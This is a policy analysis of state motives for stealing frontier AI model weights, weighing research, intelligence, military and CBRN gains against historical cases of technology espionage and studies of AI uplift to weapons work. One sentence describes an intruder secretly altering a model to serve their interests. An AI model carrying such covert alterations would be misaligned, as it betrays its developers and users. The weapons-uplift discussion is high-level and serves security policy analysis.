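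The thief would still be short of chips and training methods. Banerjee thinks weights reveal a model's architecture but not much else about how the developer made it, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. If research needs both good models and many chips, a thief with the stolen model would still be held back by its shortage of chips. Aschenbrenner's claim that the lead would vanish holds only if chips matter much less than models. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter limits on chips as well as on distillation, which makes sense only if chips matter a good deal.

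Even with these limits, research is probably the largest gain for a state with a serious AI industry. Unlike most other gains, it can have lasting effects even if the lead is short, because what the state learns in those seven months goes into its next models.

### Intelligence work, armies and CBRN weapons

A spy agency can already run an open-weight model in its own building, where no foreign company sees its files. Stolen weights would only give it a better model. For translating and sorting intercepted messages, a model seven months behind the frontier is probably good enough for most of the work. The gain may be larger for analysis that depends on long chains of reasoning, but that gain would also end once open models caught up.

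Armed forces are slow to adopt software, so a seven-month lead could run out before a new targeting system reached any unit. Engineering work on drones or missiles would benefit sooner, and the designs would stay useful after the lead ended. Stolen weights would therefore help conventional forces, but it is hard to estimate how much.

For CBRN weapons, two of the terms favour theft. Safeguards make paid access a poor alternative, and a weapon design outlasts the model that helped produce it. But a state with a mature program has a very good alternative in its own scientists and test data. The capability tests in the next section address how much a model adds to a state program. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) wrote in *AI Integrity* that AI systems were not yet instrumental to weapons development but could become so in the near future.

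This is why the third premise of the weapons account looked weak. China and Russia are among the states best able to steal weights, and both already have large nuclear arsenals. Most states that lack only a few crucial specialists don't have hackers that good. North Korea is an exception, because it has some of the world's most active hackers, its weapons program is still developing, and sanctions cut it off from foreign experts and equipment. But it has carried out six nuclear tests, so it doesn't need a model to explain the basics of a warhead.

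### Denial and resale

Stealing a model leaves the owner's copy intact, so a state that wants to hold a rival back would do better to damage the model than to copy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on sabotage. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and they hope the threat will discourage such bids. They want weights secured mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, for whom help with weapons matters a great deal.

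On this view, superpowers mostly engage in sabotage, and securing weights is a form of nonproliferation. But an attack on a data centre is hard to hide and could start a wider conflict. Secretly copying the weights is a less conspicuous way to avoid falling far behind, so a government that feared escalation might prefer theft. Banerjee and Aarne describe a further option, in which an intruder secretly alters a model to serve their own interests. A state that could access the weights would have to choose among these options, because the discovery of one would probably ruin the others.

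A state might also steal weights to sell them. Banerjee guesses that another state might pay more than $100 million for them, though he doubts their value when open models are only months behind. Such a sum might tempt North Korea. If the buyer wanted the model for a weapons program, weapons would be part of the reason for the theft, even though the thief wanted money. But resale would make discovery more likely, and North Korean hackers already steal cryptocurrency, which doesn't go out of date as model weights do.

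### An example with three states

The numbers in this table are invented. Gains and costs are in points on each state's own scale, so they can't be compared across columns.

| | AI rival with a mature arsenal | Sanctioned state with strong hackers | Moderately resourced state with weak hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in cyber operations and intelligence | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Gain in AI research | 60 | 1 | 1 |
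| Gain for economy and conventional forces | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Gain in CBRN weapons | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| Cost of operation and discovery | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| **Expected gain, all uses** | **44.8** | **12.75** | **1.4** |
| Expected gain without weapons | 44 | 7.75 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain from weapons alone | 0.8 | 5 | 1.2 |

The AI rival steals the model with or without the weapons gain. It would not do so without the strategic gains, but these would have to fall by more than 40% to change its decision. AI research is the only use whose removal alone changes the decision, because it lowers the expected gain to 20.8, which is less than the cost. A shortage of chips could therefore deter this state more effectively than anything to do with weapons.

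The sanctioned state resembles North Korea. It steals the model only if it gets both kinds of gain, so both weapons help and general strategic value drive the theft. But this result depends on small differences. With a 25% chance of success and a cost of 10, the total gain has to exceed 40, and the strategic uses are worth only 31. If the cyber gain were 35 instead of 25, the state would steal the model even if it were useless for weapons. The same would happen if the chance of success rose from 25% to 35%, because 35% of 31 is 10.85, which exceeds the cost of 10. So the weaker a developer's security is, the less a state like this needs the weapons motive. If the weapons gain were below 9 and the other numbers stayed at their original values, the state would not steal the model.

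The moderately resourced state has the strongest weapons motive, but it doesn't try to steal the weights because it would almost certainly fail. Theft would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 14%. At 20%, it would steal the weights, and only for weapons uplift. The weapons account describes this state best, but the state is more likely to get the weights from another thief or a leak than from its own operation.

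Different numbers could favour the weapons account, but only if a rival's arsenal had a serious gap that a model could fill, or its chip shortage were so severe that research and economic uses were worth almost nothing. Neither seems likely for China. A state with capable hackers, few chips and an unfinished weapons program already has such a shortage, so whether the weapons account holds there depends on how the weapons gain compares with the cyber gain.

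### What this kind of reasoning cannot settle

Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how much stolen weights would be worth to them, and the governments may not know either. A state has to decide whether to steal the weights before it has them, based on what its officials believe the model can do. If they overestimate how much it would help with weapons, that belief could be the main motive for theft even if the model wouldn't help at all. Similarly, leaders' expectation of an intelligence explosion could be the main motive even if one never happens.

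The model also treats a state as one careful buyer. In practice, a hacking unit may have standing orders to break into every important technology company, and may decide what to take after it gets in. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a Russian espionage group that hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates in 2019. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the group then picked about 200 of them for closer attention. If states approach AI companies this way, no single use of an AI model explains the break-in, and a particular use could be decisive only in the later decision to copy the weights.

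The motives behind a state's decision to steal weights may also be hard to separate. A state that steals a general model gets all of its abilities at once, and the official who approves the theft never has to say which of them would have been enough to justify it.

Agreement among the several writers who rank AI research so highly doesn't add much independent support either. Aschenbrenner, Banerjee and *AI 2027* belong to the same small, mostly American debate about AI risk, and they argue from similar premises about how fast AI will improve. An intelligence chief in Pyongyang might share none of those premises and simply want a tool that helps steal more money.

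## How much an AI model adds to a state weapons program

The first premise of the weapons account is that a capable enough model would substantially help state weapons programs. This is hard to deny, since some level of ability would surely be enough. People disagree about whether models have reached that level and which programs they would help. A common objection is that the states best able to steal a model have mature programs, which already have the experts, materials, facilities and tested designs they need. This objection holds if a model mainly replaces expertise that a program lacks. But a model may also make existing experts and data more productive, in which case a mature program could gain more than a weak one.

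### What held earlier programs back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that materials and written instructions were rarely enough to make a biological weapons program succeed. Scientists also needed tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by working beside someone who already has it) and an organisation that let them pass it on.

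Biopreparat, which ran much of the Soviet biological weapons program from the 1970s under cover of civilian research, employed tens of thousands of people. Its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had documents from other Soviet scientists and some experienced staff, but it still took several years to mass-produce an anthrax weapon based on those scientists' work. Secrecy made it harder to pass on knowledge, because the authorities kept teams working on related problems from talking to each other.

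Iraq restarted its biological weapons program in the mid-1980s, after an attempt in the 1970s failed. Within about five years it had made thousands of litres of agent and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads. But the agent was of poor quality, and the weapons would have spread it badly. Iraq had money, imported equipment and trained scientists, but little experience turning an agent into a weapon.

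Nuclear weapons programs have mostly lacked fissile material. Even the Manhattan Project was mainly an industrial effort to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, according to Vox's report from Los Alamos, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from public information. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. Iraq, by contrast, spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium and never made enough for a bomb. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design on the black market, but gave up its program in 2003 without a working enrichment plant.

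A model that could explain warhead physics would have done little for Iraq or Libya. It might have helped their engineers get centrifuges to run, but it couldn't have supplied the uranium or hidden the factory. Biological programs look more likely to benefit, because they lacked something closer to knowledge.

### Whether a model can supply practical skill

If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a model mostly offers a weapons program knowledge that can be written down, which was already the easiest kind to get. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, as well as past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The bomber's case shows that a determined person can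 sometimes succeed without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, and a single success doesn't show how many people tried and failed.

Models have also become better at giving the kind of advice an experienced colleague gives. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from doing worse than world-class experts to comfortably beating them on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The experts answered questions in their own specialities. A model can also answer follow-up questions and examine a photograph of a failed experiment, which a manual cannot do.

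A model helps less with the organisational problems that Ouagrham-Gormley describes. It could in principle pass on what one team has learned to another, but a security service that forbids its scientists to talk to each other may also forbid them to share a model.

### Trials with novices

Most experiments have tested people with little training, because developers' concern about terrorism centers on them. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans from participants with Claude 4 models and found fewer critical failures in them. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so the models had probably improved enough to help.

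Other computer-based tests support the same conclusion. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it.

Results from real laboratories are much weaker. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no benefit from Claude, though everyone did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks. The company took the participants' performance as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. It then co-sponsored a larger study.

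*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Each worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off, while the other 76 people had only the internet.

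Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight handicap to a large benefit.

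So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success at the core tasks. Experts and forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Participants in both groups said YouTube helped more than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models are also now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and newer models may make fewer of the errors that held people back.

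A study by Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI had a more positive result. Its laboratory task was to produce and purify insulin with bacteria. Los Alamos concluded that AI can raise novices' skill at complex biological experiments, for harmful as well as useful purposes.

### What experts gain

A state can hire people who already know how to work in a laboratory, so trials with novices could overstate or understate how much a model would help it. Models in the trial by Hong and colleagues often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A specialist can reject errors that a novice may miss and use the rest of the advice, which would make AI more useful to experts than to novices. But a specialist may also know most of what the model gets right, and so gain less from it.

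The trial also removed obstacles that a state might overcome easily but a small group would not. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of completing one project. They had at most 156 hours each, while a state team can work for years. A null result under those conditions is very weak evidence that a state team would gain nothing.

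Developers have published a few judgments about how much their models help experts. In September 2024, OpenAI found that its o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but it considered the risk limited because such experts already knew so much. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, information from that model saves even experts substantial time, and the model shows considerable skill at combining knowledge from different fields. That helps people who already have the expertise, but saving time on some tasks is much less than making a new weapon possible.

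Anthropic has been more cautious about novel weapons. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. The next edition, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Anthropic's weapons threshold was based on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. The company stopped short of saying that its models could, according to the broker Webull's news feed. It again rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, but raised its rating for known weapons from very low to low.

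This is the most direct public judgment on the first premise of the weapons account, and it doesn't support the claim that models had reached the required level by July. It also doesn't establish how close they were, and developers have released stronger models since. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) calls replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. The worry matters particularly for mature programs. If a model doubles the speed of a world-leading specialist already on the team, a test for replacement could miss the gain because nobody was replaced.

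### What a trial with experts would need

To find out how much a model adds to a state program, researchers would have to test teams of experienced scientists over several months, some with the model and some without. The teams would work on harmless problems about as difficult as those in a weapons program, and the graders would not know which teams had the model. Researchers would record whether each team succeeded, how long it took, and which outside specialists it needed.

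The comparison group is just as important. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet alone, which makes sense for measuring what AI adds. To measure what theft adds, a trial would give one group the frontier model and the other the best open-weight model, with safeguards removed from both. The difference in results would probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

Such a trial would also need many people. If 40% of teams succeeded with the open model and 60% with the frontier model, researchers would need about 97 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five scientists in a team, that makes 970 people. Measuring how long teams take, rather than whether they succeed, would require fewer. If the frontier model shortened the work by one standard deviation of the variation in time between teams,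 about 17 teams in each group would be enough, or 170 people in all.

Few private organisations could recruit that many suitable scientists. A government could run a smaller version with its own weapons experts and would have strong reasons to keep the results secret.

### Frontier models in nuclear weapons laboratories

The best public evidence that a mature program sees value in a frontier model comes from the United States. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos in locked briefcases, according to Vox. The model was installed on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia superchips. By late August it was running on a classified network where scientists from all three US nuclear weapons laboratories could use it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

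Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vox he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model. After a year of the partnership, the lab reported that use had increased. This doesn't show that the model improved weapons, since people may depend on it simply because it saves them from writing code. Still, scientists with decades of data and experience seem to have found it useful.

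The laboratory needed the weights because it couldn't send classified test data to a company's servers, and it got a copy by agreement. A Russian or Chinese weapons laboratory that wanted the same American model would have to steal it or use another model.

The US effort has since grown. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science across the national laboratories. Seven of its 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the agency responsible for US warheads. Its head expects the program to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production (Williams, 2026, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*). In July NNSA (2026) unveiled plans for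 two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, and Vox described one as intended for weapons research.

The first product of this work was Aires Tide, a test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. The laboratories designed it with AI, 3D-printed it and dropped it twice from 32,000 feet in May 2026. NNSA (2026) called it 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. However, the trade publication 3Dnatives (2026) dates the project from October 2025 to March 2026 and puts the normal time at about two years, which makes development only four or five times as fast. 3D printing also contributed to the savings, so they can't all be due to AI. Sandia's project leads described AI's contribution to SIGNAL Media as the ability to produce revolutionary new designs.

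Aires Tide is also not a warhead. This report counts help with airframes as general strategic value, so the best published numbers from a nuclear weapons laboratory mostly cover engineering that any missile or aircraft program would want. Gains for warheads themselves are still mostly hoped for. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested to Vox that AI might help find a less reactive high explosive and components that are easier to make. At Livermore, physicists are using semi-autonomous AI systems to design targets for fusion experiments, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The physics overlaps with that of warheads, but the project isn't weapon design.

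Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers". Weapons laboratories have bought the fastest available computers since the 1940s, so Lin's view explains why they adopted language models so readily, but it doesn't show that the gain is small. Faster computers helped the United States keep its arsenal working after it stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

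### Where a mature program could benefit

Faster weapons development is the best-supported gain. Williams writes that the United States needs to be able to field new weapons quickly, and that this ability would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with weapons of their own. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* raises the prospect of developing new weapons systems in far less time and for less money. Both sources come from organisations promoting their own program. Much of the delay in a warhead program also comes from steps other than design, such as making plutonium cores, meeting safety rules and waiting for money from Congress. A model can help plan that work but can't do the physical production.

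AI could also help states that don't test their weapons. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Los Alamos now uses the results to help predict by computer how ageing weapons will behave. Some older nuclear research survives only as handwritten notes or photographic film, which Genesis is meant to search. This is needed because even the most mature program can be missing expertise. In the 2000s the United States found that it had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in one of its warheads, which delayed the warhead's refurbishment by about a year.

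This gain depends on the test data the state already has. A stolen general commercial model would not include American test data, so the state would have to use its own. Russia inherited the results of 715 Soviet tests, while China has results from 45 and North Korea from six. A better model could help China get more out of its results, but North Korea would have much less to work with. If models help warhead designers by getting more out of existing test data, the largest nuclear programs gain the most, contrary to the usual objection.

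For biological programs, the most worrying possibility is a new agent, which a state might want because its enemies have vaccines or detectors for existing ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which warns that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". That warning is about biotechnology in general. An agent proposed by a model would still need laboratory work and testing, which would face the practical obstacles Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

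A model might also make a program easier to hide. Western governments learned much of what they know about Biopreparat from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. A program that needs fewer specialists has fewer people who can defect, and a state that runs its own copy of a model leaves no record of its questions with a foreign company. This would help a covert biological program most. It would help a nuclear program less, because outsiders usually look for enrichment plants, reactors and equipment purchases, which a model does little to conceal.

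### What theft adds to these gains

A weapons program may gain a lot from AI but little from stealing a model. A weapon design may outlast the model that helped produce it, but a state that can't steal that model can wait until its own models reach the same level and then produce the same design. If its models are seven months behind, theft brings the design forward by at most about seven months.

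That is little for a warhead that takes years to develop and stays in service for decades. It could matter more to a state in a hurry, such as one that expects a war. The same calculation applies to a state that relies on Chinese open-weight models. The calculation would no longer hold if publishers of open models kept weapons-related knowledge out of them, or if developers kept their best models private and rivals fell further behind.

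Chinese weapons laboratories could therefore use a Chinese model to do roughly what Los Alamos has done. The American experience supports a weak version of the weapons account's first premise, that a mature program values a frontier model. It gives much less support to the second, that such a program would want to steal one.

Public claims about the American program could still motivate theft. Russian or Chinese officials may read that AI made a nuclear test vehicle 15 times cheaper and conclude that they need the same model.

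### Likely gains by type of program

Which states fall into which group depends partly on intelligence judgments. Nine states have nuclear weapons. According to the US threat assessment that Anthropic cites, several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical programs. In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department said that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programs. It also judged that Iran had not given up its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and raised concerns about Chinese research with possible weapons uses. The governments concerned deny having such programs.

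Outsiders know little about how capable these biological programs are. Russia may have kept much of Biopreparat's expertise, or it may have lost many of the people who had that expertise. If it lost them, its program would count as reviving, and a model that can stand in for retired specialists would be worth more to it. The ratings below are therefore rough judgments about each type of program, and they apply to access to a frontier model by any route.

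| Type of program | What limits it most | Likely gain from a frontier model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature nuclear, such as those of the United States, Russia and China | Production capacity, ageing weapons and the lack of new tests | Faster engineering and better use of old test data; small compared with the value of the existing arsenal | Moderate that there is a gain, low about its size |
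| Mature biological, possibly Russia | Development and testing of new agents | Time saved for experts; perhaps help with new agents as models improve | Low |
| Reviving or covert biological | Lost specialists, secrecy and fear of defectors | Moderate to large if the model can replace scarce experts, which Anthropic had not concluded by July 2026 | Low |
| Aspiring nuclear | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Small until the state has the material; some help with plant engineering | Moderate |
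| Aspiring biological | Practical skill and organisation | Large on paper, but uncertain in the laboratory | Low to moderate |

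## What states took in earlier technology theft, and why

Governments rarely explain why they stole technology, but in a few cases their own files have become public, and some of these name the ministry or factory that requested it. Several of the best-known thefts were clearly for nuclear weapons, but many more were for electronics, aircraft and industrial technology.

### Thefts for a first bomb

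The Soviet theft of American atomic secrets in the 1940s is the clearest case of a theft for a weapons program. In 1941 Soviet intelligence learned that Britain was working on a bomb. In March 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, read the stolen papers and listed what he still wanted to know, so the scientists were soon telling the spies what to look for. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the Soviet project, insisted on copying it because the Americans had shown that it worked. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy.

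The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which would mean they saved it two or three years. In September 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own, so two years seems a reasonable guess. Even that may be too high, because uranium was scarce and a finished design is of little use until there is plutonium to build it with. The Soviet Union could use what it stole because its physicists were good enough to check the figures.

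Pakistan started from much further back. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company Urenco. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister on his own initiative to offer his help. He went home in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan lacked much of the precision industry it needed, so it bought components in Europe, and it didn't make weapons-grade uranium until the first half of the 1980s. Khan later ran the black-market network that supplied Libya.

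Both states stole mainly for help building weapons. A bomb design has hardly any other use, and although a centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel, Pakistan wanted the bomb. Neither state had nuclear weapons, and each had a rival that had just tested or used one. Soviet spies in America were also stealing much else at the time. Gus Weiss, a former White House official, notes in *The Farewell Dossier*, his history of a later Soviet operation, that two members of Julius Rosenberg's spy ring went on to set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry.

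### Chinese interest in American warheads

A state with a working arsenal may still have a use for stolen weapons knowledge. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but in May 1999 a US House committee under Christopher Cox accused it of stealing design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

US intelligence agencies had reached a more cautious conclusion a month earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*, China had been trying to collect American nuclear weapons technology since at least the late 1970s. Its spies had obtained at least basic design information on several modern warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. The agencies thought this had probably sped up China's work on future weapons by helping its designers avoid less promising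 approaches. They thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

The CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), written by the outside experts who reviewed the assessment, gives three motives for China: its need to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, its regional concerns, and the missile defences it expected others to build. Smaller warheads would have let China put its missiles on mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy. The lack of them was a serious gap in its arsenal, and the weapons account depends on gaps of this kind.

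Critics doubted much of the Cox Report. Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the report gave no evidence that anyone had passed on documents with detailed warhead designs. The W88 claim relied on a 1988 Chinese document that an informant handed to the CIA in 1995. According to the committee's own account, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, the CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, though its analysts still thought the document contained American design information. The FBI spent years investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the judge then apologised to him.

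The value of the stolen information is also in doubt. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, thought it extremely unlikely that stolen information could lead to a new generation of warheads without nuclear tests, and China stopped testing in July 1996. By 1999, the intelligence agencies had seen no new nuclear deployment as a result of the spying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the cases, US agencies reportedly believed by late 2000 that Chinese spies had taken more missile technology than nuclear secrets. The missile technology included heat shields, which could count as part of either the missile or the warhead.

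The criticisms mostly leave intact the narrower finding that China, which already had nuclear weapons, sought and got some classified information about better ones. A state with a mature weapons program can therefore still have a weapons motive for theft when it has a particular gap to fill. But China wanted designs that the United States had proved in tests, which a commercial AI model doesn't contain, so the precedent is better evidence that a state would break into a weapons laboratory than that it would break into OpenAI.

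### What Soviet ministries ordered

In 1981 French intelligence obtained some 4,000 KGB documents from Vladimir Vetrov, codenamed Farewell, an engineer who evaluated stolen technology. The documents described a system for stealing Western technology to order. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made many of the details public.

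Equipment designers in 12 Soviet industrial ministries wrote requests for documents or hardware. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, approved the requests, set a spending limit for each, and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. It could draw on about half a billion roubles a year, or roughly $1.4 billion. Between 1976 and 1980 the system fully met more than 3,500 requests.

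About half of these were for the electronics and communications industries. The ministry that built nuclear weapons ranked seventh of the 12, and its total included requests about high-energy lasers. Some nuclear work may appear under other ministries, since Soviet spies also collected documents on heat shields for missile warheads. Still, the ranking is consistent with the Soviet Union stealing mainly where it was behind. The country had hundreds of its own nuclear tests to learn from, and the Pentagon considered it a world leader in chemical warfare.

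The requests are better evidence of broad military demand than of economic demand. The CIA's 1982 paper *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* stated that the commission gave top priority to the needs of military ministries. A separate program under the Ministry of Foreign Trade obtained embargoed equipment in bulk, but much of it also went to factories that made weapons.

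The best-documented success was in conventional aircraft. By Soviet estimates, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved the aviation and radar industries five years of development and 35 million roubles. Soviet designers used the American methods in a new generation of fighter radars. More than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. The new weapons were more sophisticated but took about as long to field as earlier ones.

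Copying electronics was harder. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* estimated that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses and didn't appear to be catching up. Engineers can learn a chip's layout from a stolen sample, but making copies requires a factory that can carry out the same process. The panel thought that copying might have widened the gap by tying Soviet industry to old Western equipment.

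The figures are uncertain. The National Academies warned that Soviet officials may have exaggerated their successes to their superiors. Estimates of the share of requests that the spies met range from about a third a year in the Pentagon paper to between two thirds and three quarters in Weiss's account of the KGB's technology branch. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to publicise its paper. Gates (1985), then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in a covering letter that thousands of copies would go to defence contractors, foreign governments and others.

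Counts and spending are also poor guides to priority. The commission allowed 4.5 million roubles for an American machine that tests memory chips, but only 170,000 for a cruise missile's computer memory, which had a higher priority code. The Soviet Union judged only 5 to 10% of the requests it met, or about 175 to 350, to be the most significant for military research. The ministry in seventh place might have had several of those.

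### East German industrial espionage

East Germany's security service, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its spies sent from the West. The database, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989. It includes the work of spies who were never caught, which a list of court cases would leave out.

Many of the orders came from industry. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Spies delivered material on the chip in 1988. The Stasi had a branch office inside the company.

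Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to test whether the spying raised productivity. In the 2017 working paper that preceded it, they used keywords to assign 151,627 of the items to 16 industrial sectors. About two thirds concerned computers, office machines and electronics. Chemicals ranked second, with far fewer items.

For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They then tested whether the productivity gap between West and East Germany narrowed more in sectors about which the spies had sent more information. They allowed for each side's own research, measured by patents, and for how far behind the East German sector was at the start.

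Because the Stasi might have favoured sectors that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden disappearance of some informants. The estimated effects were somewhat larger. They also looked for an effect on West Germany's gap with other developed economies, where there should have been none, and found none.

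The published study estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. The working paper had found a much smaller effect, with the productivity gap of 189% growing by 6.3 percentage points without espionage, which lowers the same ratio by only 2 or 3%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the method. In electronics, the working paper put the gap at 416% with espionage and 562% without it. A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit.

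This is good evidence that stealing for economic reasons can bring economic benefits. It doesn't help much in comparing motives, because East Germany had no nuclear weapons program to steal for. Glitz and Meyersson also had no productivity figures for the armed forces, so they left purely military keywords out of the analysis, although "Military Technology" was a common one.

### Chinese espionage since 2000

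The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, has listed 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Of the cases whose purpose it could identify, 54% were attempts to get commercial technology, 29% military technology, and 17% information about civilian agencies or politicians. The stolen commercial technology included rice seeds and Ford designs taken for a Chinese carmaker. Some of the military cases involved data on the F-35 fighter and the C-17 transport aircraft.

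Few of the known cases listed for 2000 to early 2015 involved nuclear weapons. Hackers took nuclear test and design data from a naval weapons station in 2003, stole information from nuclear laboratories in 2007 and tried again at one of them in 2011, so the interest that the 1999 assessment described had not disappeared.

The commercial share does not directly measure what the Chinese government wants. Private Chinese citizens carried out 41% of the thefts, and some may have wanted a better job or a business of their own. CSIS also left out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, which would raise the commercial share, and many attempts to smuggle weapons and other controlled goods, which would raise the military share. CSIS warns that its categories overlap because many thefts had both commercial and military value.

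In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to restrict commercial espionage by governments, and reported cases fell sharply before rising again within a year. If the fall was real, it suggests that Beijing had enough control over the spying to reduce it when it had a diplomatic reason to.

Nobody knows how many cases are missing from the public record. Breaking Defense published an analysis of 595 discovered Chinese cases that left open whether they were 90% of the total or 10%. The missing cases may also differ in kind from the known ones. A company that loses a design can sue, while a weapons laboratory may keep the loss secret, which would make nuclear theft look rarer than it is. But counterintelligence officers watch weapons laboratories more closely than seed companies, which could have the opposite effect. The Soviet and East German files avoid part of this problem because they come from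 the thieves, and electronics ranks at or near the top in both.

### How far behind the thief was

Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped most in the East German sectors already closest to West Germany's level. The other cases fit the same pattern. Soviet physicists could use Fuchs's description within four years, and Soviet aircraft designers could use American radar documents because they already built good radars. Pakistan needed foreign suppliers as well as designs, and Libya failed even with foreign parts.

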